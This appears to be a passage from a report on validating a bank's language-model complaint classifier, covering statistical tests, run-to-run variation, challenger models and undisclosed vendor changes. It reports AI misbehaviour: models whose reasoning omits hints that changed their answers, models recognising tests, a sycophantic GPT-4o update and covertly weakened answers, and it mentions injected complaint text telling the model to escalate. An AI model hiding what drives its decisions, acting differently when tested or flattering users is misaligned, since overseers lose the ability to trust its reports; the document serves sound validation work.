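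Suppose validators write 400 serious complaints, each in fluent and in broken English. The system escalates only the fluent version in 12 pairs and only the broken version in two. The validators test just these 14 pairs, because pairs with matching outcomes don't show which version the system favors. If fluency made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one escalated, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used. Random variation between runs does not invalidate it, because chance changes should favor each version equally.

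The method depends on changing only the attribute in question. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check the altered applications, and the check removed 42% of the candidate attributes. They tested the whole procedure by planting biases in a model through its system prompt. The procedure found 85% of the biases that the prompt told the model to keep out of its stated reasoning.

Validators should also test hostile inputs, because anyone can write a complaint. A customer may add a line instructing the model to escalate, and a fraudster with access to a customer's email may try to prevent escalation. Validators can add such text to complaints with known marks and see whether the marks change. They should also test accidental problems, such as very long complaints or attachments that convert badly into text.

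### Repeating the same input

If a model marks a complaint "escalate" with probability p, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For the complaint discussed earlier, p is 0.8, so the probability of disagreement is 32%. A customer's treatment would then depend partly on luck, which is hard to defend even if average recall is above 95%.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but *M-GATE* (2026) explains that it does not guarantee identical answers. When two tokens are nearly tied, small numerical differences on the vendor's machines can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Many newer models do not allow this setting.

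How much a model's answers vary depends on what the validator counts as a difference. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks at a temperature of 0, with 16 runs per condition. Two small models produced identical text every time. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, produced identical text in 12.5% of runs, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 36%. They conclude that such a model is unsuitable for regulated work, but their measure counts a changed comma as a failure.

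A model's decisions can be far more consistent than its text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five hosted models that return a choice and its probability. Four models made the same choice every time and the fifth did so in 96% of cases, although the underlying numbers often differed. For one model, only 36% of the outputs were identical to the last digit. For the complaint system, the validator should count changed marks and, if the bank keeps the model's reasons, check those separately.

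A couple of repeats will not find every complaint whose label varies between runs. If the system wrongly marks a serious complaint "routine" one time in 20, five runs have a 23% chance of revealing the error and 20 runs have a 64% chance. At the price quoted earlier for GPT-6 Astra, sending 400 complaints of 1,000 tokens 20 times costs about $80, excluding the charge for the answers. The 8,000 answers do not make the Wilson interval narrower, because they cover only 400 complaints.

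### Can the model explain itself?

A business unit might suggest that validators could see inside the model more easily by asking it why it marked a complaint "routine", or by reading the reasoning that many newer models generate before they answer (the reasoning trace). If these explanations were reliable, they could replace much of the testing.

In the best-known experiment on this, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail don't indicate that reasoning is honest.

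Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79% when the hint was an answer from a supposedly hacked answer key, but only 36% when the hint was a claim about what the model had answered before.

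These rates depend heavily on method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same responses differently raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. A validator should therefore not apply either study's percentage to another model. Still, both studies found that a model's reasoning often leaves out something that changed its answer.

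It also matters whether the customer can see the model's reasoning trace or only its final answer. In a rougher check based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 88% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that receives only a short reason with each answer may be reading the less informative part of the output.

The hints in these experiments are artificial, but Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions in ordinary decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion rather than a majority one. Where the decision changed, only 12% of responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

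Retrieval may make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as an email search. When the answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to disclose this if the information had come from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The questions covered topics such as politics and ethics, but a complaint system that retrieves documents also receives information through a tool.

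*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to experiments with hints. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. This is a good reason not to read the percentages as a measure of honesty. But it offers a bank little reassurance, because a loan file that omits a factor that changed the decision is a poor record whatever happened inside the model.

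Young also cites the view that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. If a trace misquotes the complaints policy, for example, the validator knows where to look. But a sensible explanation does not prove that nothing else influenced the model's answer.

Explanations become more useful when the validator turns them into predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification, then had them classify the edited text to check. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence first, the edits looked more like human reasoning but often worked less well.

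A validator could do the same with complaints. Suppose the system marks a complaint "routine" and its output includes the explanation that the customer had already received a refund. The validator can delete the refund from the input and run the system again. If the complaint is still marked "routine", the refund was not decisive.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can change its decision. If the live system asks only for a mark, the validator should measure recall without asking for reasons, and investigate the reasons in separate runs.

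### Can the model tell that it is a test?

All of this testing relies on the model behaving in the test as it will in use. Language models can often distinguish a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same vendor.

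Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can detect a test, but not whether it would notice unprompted or act on what it noticed. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for version 4.5. Yet version 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11% for version 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six models it examined, but finding it requires access to a model's internals, which an API does not give.

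The consequences for sorting complaints are uncertain. Researchers worry most that a model will behave well because it is being tested, and these experiments did not measure whether a model classifies documents more accurately in a test. A bank can also avoid the problem more easily than a vendor can. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the tasks in a test match those in deployment, they should raise the same suspicion in both settings, so the test remains reasonably representative.

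The complaint system's live requests come from software in a fixed format, so they are easy to imitate. The validator can send real past complaints through the same prompt, retrieval and filters, keep words like "test" out of the request, and mix ordinary complaints with difficult ones. Hostile inputs are harder to disguise. In the Beam report, the model remarked on being tested about as often in the developer's safety tests as in real use, except in tests that tried to trick it into breaking its rules. A bank should therefore trust a good score on hostile inputs less than the same score on ordinary complaints.

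## What does comparison with a second model prove?

Validators often benchmark the model in use (the incumbent) by running a second model (the challenger) on the same inputs and comparing the answers. For some models, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept benchmarking instead of an assessment of the model's theory.

The complaint system in the invented example has only two marks, "routine" and "escalate". If the incumbent and the challenger mark a complaint differently, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

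### Choosing a challenger

Another vendor's language model is the easiest challenger to set up, because the bank can send it the same prompt and complaints. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by a firm that tests AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens sent. At 1,000 tokens each, a week's 10,000 complaints would cost about $20 to send, before the charge for the answers. The bank would also need a second contract, and a second company would receive its customers' complaints. Either company may change its model, so if the two began to disagree more often, the bank would not know which had changed.

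Using the same prompt for both models can hide a fault in the prompt. For example, if the prompt doesn't mention customers who cannot afford food, both models may mark complaints from those customers "routine", and their agreement would look reassuring. To check for this, someone who has not seen the prompt can write a second one from the complaints policy. Validators should try both prompts on both models, or they will not know whether a disagreement comes from the prompt or the model.

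The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so the bank can run the model on its own machines. The bank has to pay for hardware and staff, but no complaints leave the bank, and validators can read the logprobs that vendors have been withdrawing. When the open-weight model disagrees with the vendor's model, validators learn much the same as they would from a disagreement with another vendor's model.

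The main advantage of an open-weight model is that the bank can freeze it. Suppose the incumbent and a frozen challenger disagree on 16 of the bank's 400 serious test complaints today and on 40 in six months. The complaints and the challenger are the same, so the incumbent has probably changed. If disagreements rose on new complaints instead, the cause might be a change in what customers complain about. Validators should first check how much the frozen model's marks vary between runs, because a model with fixed weights can still mark the same complaint differently.

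The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party treated American companies' use of these models as a security risk in a joint report of 20 November 2026. The committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance, and warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies investigated, including Airbnb and DoorDash, used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

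A challenger that only marks complaints on an isolated machine can do much less damage than a model connected to a bank's other systems. But a fixed reference doesn't have to be the strongest model available. A somewhat weaker American or European model would stay just as constant, so a US bank has little reason to choose a Chinese model and have to defend it. The committees also say that major Chinese developers harvested the outputs of American models to copy their capabilities. A model trained on the incumbent's answers may have learned some of the incumbent's mistakes, which would make it a poor challenger.

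The bank could also train a simple classifier on its own past complaints. One common kind gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and escalates the complaint if the total is high enough. It costs almost nothing to run, and validators can see which words produced each result. If the classifier escalates a complaint because of the words "power of attorney" and the incumbent does not, they know which part of the complaint to check. But many of the disagreements will be the classifier's own mistakes, because it handles unusual wording poorly.

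Most of the classifier's cost comes from preparing labelled complaints, which must not overlap with the test set. If the labels only record what staff escalated in the past, the classifier will learn to miss the complaints that staff missed. The bank should also validate the classifier, since SR 26-2 probably covers it. The classifier can show whether the bank needs a language model at all. If it matched the recall of the vendor's closed model, the bank could do without a model it cannot inspect.

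Human reviewers are the most expensive challengers, because specialists would need 500 hours to read one week's complaints at three minutes each. They should not see the incumbent's mark first, because it may sway them. When a specialist who knows the policy disagrees with the incumbent, the incumbent is probably wrong, although specialists also make mistakes. Comparing the system with ordinary complaints staff shows instead how well the bank would do without it. If those staff used to catch 90% of serious complaints, a system that catches 96% is an improvement, even if it doesn't meet the bank's standard.

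### Which model is better?

Suppose the bank tries a second vendor's model on the 400 serious complaints in its labelled test set. The incumbent misses 16 and the challenger misses 20, including ten that both models miss.

| | Challenger catches | Challenger misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent catches | 374 | 10 | 384 |
| Incumbent misses | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The incumbent's recall is 96% and the challenger's is 95%, so a business unit that prefers the incumbent may call it the better model. McNemar's test checks whether the evidence supports that claim, using the 16 complaints on which the models disagreed. The challenger was wrong on ten of these and the incumbent on six.

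If the models were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to six, in either direction, would be

p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + … + C(16,6)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 14,893 / 65,536 ≈ 0.45,

where C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k complaints from 16. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large about 45% of the time, so the test does not show that either is better. A split of 13 to three would have been convincing by the usual standard of p below 0.05, but 12 to four would not.

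The test also does not show that the models are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall runs from about one percentage point in the challenger's favour to three points in the incumbent's. In a week with 500 serious complaints, switching to the challenger could mean from five fewer misses to 15 more. The bank would need a much larger test to establish a difference as small as one point. With 1,800 serious complaints and the same proportions, the split would be 45 to 27 and p would be about 0.045.

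Validators should run the same comparison on routine complaints. A challenger with slightly lower recall may still be the better choice if it sends specialists far fewer complaints that they don't need to read.

### The complaints that both models missed

If the two models' errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be

400 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.8.

The models shared ten, more than 12 times as many. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because some complaints are hard for any reader. Some of the labels may also be wrong, so specialists should re-read any complaint where both models' answers differ from the label.

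Without labels, nobody would notice these ten complaints. The validator would see two models that gave the same mark to 384 of the 400 complaints, and might take 96% agreement as a sign of accuracy. With two marks, the numbers of errors and disagreements are related as follows:

incumbent's errors + challenger's errors = disagreements + 2 × shared errors.

Here, the two models' errors add up to the number of disagreements plus twice the number of shared errors: 16 + 20 = 16 + 2 × 10. A validator without labels knows only the number of disagreements, which proves that the two models made at least 16 errors between them but sets no upper limit on the total.

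A validator might try to estimate how many serious complaints both models missed with capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals they cannot see. Suppose specialists read every complaint that either model escalated and found 390 serious ones, of which the incumbent had caught 384, the challenger 380 and both 374. If the models erred independently, the total number of serious complaints would be about 384 × 380 / 374, or 390.2. The validator would conclude that both models missed almost none, when they had both missed ten.

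Shared errors also limit what the bank gains by combining models. If it escalated every complaint that either model marked "escalate", it would catch 390 of the 400, just enough to meet its standard with 95% confidence. If the models' errors were independent, it would catch about 399. The challenger would also become part of the system, so the bank would need something else to check the system against.

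### How often do language models share errors?

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies list reliance on common data and methods as a source of aggregate risk. Vendors train their models in similar ways on much of the same public text, so the models are likely to share some errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and another with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

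Choosing a different vendor did little to reduce shared errors. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy adding about 5.5 points, so a bank that chooses the two most accurate models may end up with two that make similar mistakes.

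Models from different vendors can also be near-duplicates. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A bank that used one of these models and tested it against the other would have learned almost nothing from the comparison.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to sorting complaints. They subtracted the human ratings from each model's ratings and measured how strongly the differences correlated between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. That figure may be somewhat too high, because an unusual human rating would make both models look wrong in the same direction.

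The leaderboard measure does not transfer directly to the complaint system. With only two marks, two models that are both wrong always agree, so any pair would score 100%. The bank needs to know how often the models fail on the same complaints. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does this:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

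When each answer is marked right or wrong, o is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if they erred independently. A κ of 0 means the models overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they overlap completely. In the invented example, o is 0.96 and e is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.914, so κ is about 0.53. The models' 96% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two independent models with these accuracies would agree about 91% of the time.

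The full version of the measure, called CAPA, uses the models' probabilities when available. If one model gives "escalate" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, their marks differ, but CAPA treats the models as very similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and applied CAPA to them. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that similarities between one developer's models would not distort the result. The errors of more capable models overlapped more. Question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason, because harder questions produced only slightly more overlap.

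Both studies used models that are now old, and mostly multiple-choice questions. Wrong answer keys may also exaggerate the trend. Kim and colleagues' leaderboards draw on MMLU, which has an error rate of about 6.7%. When two models correctly answer a question whose official answer is wrong, the method counts a shared error, and this happens more often as models improve. But wrong answer keys cannot explain every case, because the Google and Writer models were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, more than three times MMLU's error rate.

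Adding more models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any employer would reject, but the models' rankings were still far from independent.

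### Models of similar rank can fail differently

Two models may share many errors but behave differently when they are unsure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, includes a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines 150 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it was wrong on only 15% of the questions.

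In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra slightly ahead of both. Each model's effort setting controls how much reasoning it does. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%. In October, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%. Because the rate can vary with effort, validators should record a challenger's settings along with its name.

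These rates come from factual questions and do not predict how often a model will miss a serious complaint, but they suggest that the bank could usefully add a third mark, "unsure". With only two marks, a model that cannot tell whether a complaint is serious has to guess. A model that tends to admit uncertainty might use "unsure" for some of the ten complaints that both models missed. Validators could then see whether the incumbent uses it too, and how many routine complaints would go to staff as a result.

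### Using disagreement to choose what people read

Even when two models share errors, their disagreements are an efficient way to find cases worth a specialist's time. Suppose each model wrongly escalates 475 routine complaints in a live week, 300 of them in common. Specialists already read everything the incumbent escalates, so the useful disagreements are the complaints that only the challenger escalates. There would be about 180 of these a week, including seven or eight serious complaints that the incumbent missed.

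Reading those 180 complaints would take specialists about nine hours, and one in 24 would be serious. If they instead read complaints at random from the 9,045 that the incumbent marked "routine", about one in 450 would be serious, and they would need about 170 hours to find the same number of serious complaints.

This is a strong argument for running a challenger, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of recall. The incumbent would miss about 20 serious complaints a week, and the challenger would miss 12 or 13 of the same ones. Specialists who read only disagreements would never see the complaints that both models missed, so they should also read a random sample of those that both marked "routine". About one in 700 of these would be serious, so reading 200 a week would turn up one every three or four weeks.

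For this purpose, a challenger that makes different mistakes from the incumbent is more useful than one that makes few mistakes. Suppose a simple classifier misses 60 of the 400 test complaints, three times as many as the second vendor's model, but catches 12 of the incumbent's 16 misses. In a live week, it would find about 15 serious complaints that the incumbent had marked "routine". If it also raised 700 false alarms that the incumbent had not, specialists would need about 36 hours to read all of the roughly 715 complaints. About one in 48 would be serious, half the rate for the second vendor's model, but specialists would find twice as many of the incumbent's misses as they would with that model.

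## What changes behind a vendor's API, and what are customers told?

A frozen challenger can suggest that a vendor's model has changed, but it cannot show whether the vendor replaced the model or altered something around it. Pinning a version protects the bank from only some of these changes.

### What can change

| Change | How it reaches the customer | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
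| New weights under the same name | The vendor retrains the model and swaps in the result | Yes |
| Moving alias | The vendor redirects a general name to a newer version | Yes, if the bank uses the pinned name instead |
| Compression | The vendor stores the weights less precisely to save cost | Unclear |
| New serving software or hardware | The same weights run on different code or chips | No |
| Altered system prompt | The vendor edits its own standing instructions | No, but this mainly affects finished products such as ChatGPT |
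| New safety filters | A separate program blocks different requests from before | No |
| Routing | Another model answers some requests | No |
| Retirement | Requests to the old name fail | No, pinning only postpones it |

The model behind an alias can change often. In May 2026, OpenAI released "chat-latest", an alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT, and had updated it four times by October. The changelog entries give dates but do not describe how the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. For other aliases, even the date of a change can be hard to find. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked when an alias had changed, and another user could only estimate the date.

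Compression stores each of a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its calculations. A vendor that promises not to update the weights could argue that rounding them is not an update, so validators should ask whether the promise covers compression. None of the incidents described below involved compression.

### An update that passed the vendor's tests

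In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

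OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April, edited the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reports that widespread user complaints preceded these fixes. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It then promised to announce even seemingly small changes to ChatGPT, but did not mention the API. In line with that promise, its release notes for January 2026 describe a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

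OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial had both given good results, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. A vendor that can miss a change users noticed within days is unlikely to notice a change in how its model marks one bank's complaints.

Concern about such changes goes back to 2023. That year, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on some tasks, including identifying prime numbers and writing code. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. Critics replied that some of the drops reflected the format of the answers, not the model's ability. For example, the June GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted the code as a failure because it would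 not run with the marks included.

The critics were right about ability, but a change of format can still break a customer's system. Suppose the model in the complaint system started returning "Escalate." with a capital letter and a full stop, and the bank's software treated anything other than "escalate" as routine. The software would then treat serious complaints as routine even though the model had classified them correctly.

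OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a new model version could be worse at some tasks even if most measures improved. It gave this as its reason for letting API customers pin versions, as quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, another thread on its developer forum.

### Faults outside the weights

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some Claude models perform worse. Pinning a model version did not protect customers, because the faults were in how Anthropic ran the models.

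Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first fault to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem more common, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had a larger share of their requests misrouted than the average.

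The second fault sometimes put stray tokens into answers, such as Thai characters in reply to an English question. The third came from a compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for a chip, and could exclude the most likely token. That would be especially harmful in a system with only two marks. If a model gave "escalate" a probability of 0.8 and the software dropped that token, the answer would be "routine". The fault depended on conditions such as how many requests the server was processing together, so sending the same complaint again might not have reproduced it.

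Users began reporting problems in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, Anthropic told customers on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published the full explanation by 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service were less exposed, because misrouting there never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

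At the initial rate of 0.8%, about four of the invented bank's 500 serious complaints a week would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the system had missed all four, the increase would have looked like ordinary weekly variation.

Bug fixes can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In March, after fixing a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4, it had told customers they did not need to do anything. A bank whose customers send photographs of letters should rerun its tests after either fix, because even an improvement changes the system that the validator approved.

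### Instructions and default settings

A bank that uses a plain API writes its own system prompt, but one that buys a finished assistant may depend on the vendor's. A new instruction in that prompt can quickly change the assistant's answers, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok.

On 14 May 2025 someone altered the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to users on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then called the change unauthorised. According to its statement in VentureBeat, it began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change.

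Grok went through other such changes that year. In February, it briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for that change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users noticed a political shift in July after xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI reversed prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses.

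Default settings can matter as much as instructions. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, because long waits made the tool appear frozen. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they complained of worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two further problems. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt included an instruction to write shorter answers, which lowered performance by 3% in an evaluation Anthropic ran later. Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it.

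These changes did not affect the API, where customers can set the effort level themselves. The validator should check that the bank's software sets it in every request, because defaults can also differ between versions. For example, OpenAI set the default to medium for GPT-5 but to none for its successor, GPT-5.1.

### Three weeks with Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Anthropic informs users each time. In its guide for API customers, Anthropic tells them to configure the switch to Opus 4.8 themselves.

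Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests. For instance, a complaint that explains how a fraudster took control of a customer's phone might resemble a question about hacking. If the bank had not configured a second model, it might receive no mark for that complaint, so its software should send blocked complaints to a specialist. If the bank had configured a second model, the complaint would go to that model, which the validator may never have tested.

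Anthropic had also made Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours, and the next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. According to Fortune (2026), flagged API requests would then return a reason.

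A validator would struggle to detect a similar restriction by testing, though this one was not aimed at anything like complaint sorting. At a rate of 0.03%, it would weaken about three of the 10,000 answers produced in a week. The validator would be more likely to learn of it from the system card.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer. The US government had ordered it to deny access to foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Despite the company's commitment to keep the model available for at least a year, customers could not use it on 13 June.

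Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name but with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic later made Claude Opus 5 the substitute model for blocked biology requests. By the end of the summer, a validation report dated 10 June would therefore have been out of date on both the filters and the substitute model.

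### How much notice customers get

Customers hear about model retirements more reliably than about other changes, but the length of notice varies widely. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice, as does Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, first notifies customers 14 days ahead under its *Model Support Policy*.

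| Company | Notice before retirement | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | Notice may be shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Each active model has an earliest retirement date |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days for generally available models | Earliest retirement is 365 days after launch |
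| DigitalOcean | First notice 14 days ahead | Usually supports the latest two or three stable versions |

Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude follow their own schedules for retiring models. It emails customers of its own API about retirements but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. OpenAI provides a shutdown date that customers' software can look up.

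OpenAI appears to have given customers less notice than its own minimum. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that these three months were less than the required notice. Consumer users may get no notice at all. Willison (2025) records that OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT in August 2025 without a notice period, although it soon restored GPT-4o.

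An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, *Model Deprecations*, set a general minimum notice period of six months, longer than its current stated minimum. Anthropic recently gave customers 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Sixty days is enough for the invented bank to run its labelled complaints through a replacement model. But if the replacement falls short of 95% recall, the bank has to rewrite the prompt and test it on fresh complaints, which its specialists could need another 400 hours to read.

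These policies cover a model's retirement, not changes in its behaviour or in the software around it. OpenAI's compatibility policy, as copied on the API documentation site Apidog, classes changes in how a model responds to prompts between dated versions as "backwards-compatible". A replacement that accepted the same requests but missed twice as many fraud reports would still count as backwards-compatible. The policy advises customers to pin versions and run their own evaluations.

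Vendors also withdraw tools that validators use. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for all models in the October 2026 version of its API. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could run tests, to shut down on 30 November. Validators should keep their test sets and past results on the bank's own systems.

### Why vendors do not announce every change

Vendors cannot delay urgent repairs for a notice period. If OpenAI had given 60 days' warning before correcting GPT-4o, people would have kept using the sycophantic version for two more months. Anthropic also cited safety in defending its hidden restriction, arguing that it avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms.

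Cost is another reason. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. Vendors also have an incentive to make each model cheaper and faster to run. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster with its weights unchanged. If vendors had to warn customers before every such improvement, they would make fewer improvements, and customers would probably ignore most of the warnings.

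These reasons justify acting before telling customers, but not staying silent afterwards. A vendor could announce a filter update the same day without explaining how to evade the filter. But it can only report changes it knows about. Anthropic took weeks to discover its three faults in 2025, so a promise of prompt notice would not have helped its customers that August. Vendors may also make many changes they never describe, since a survey of 189 endpoints found 37 suspected changes.

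## How can a customer detect that the model has changed?

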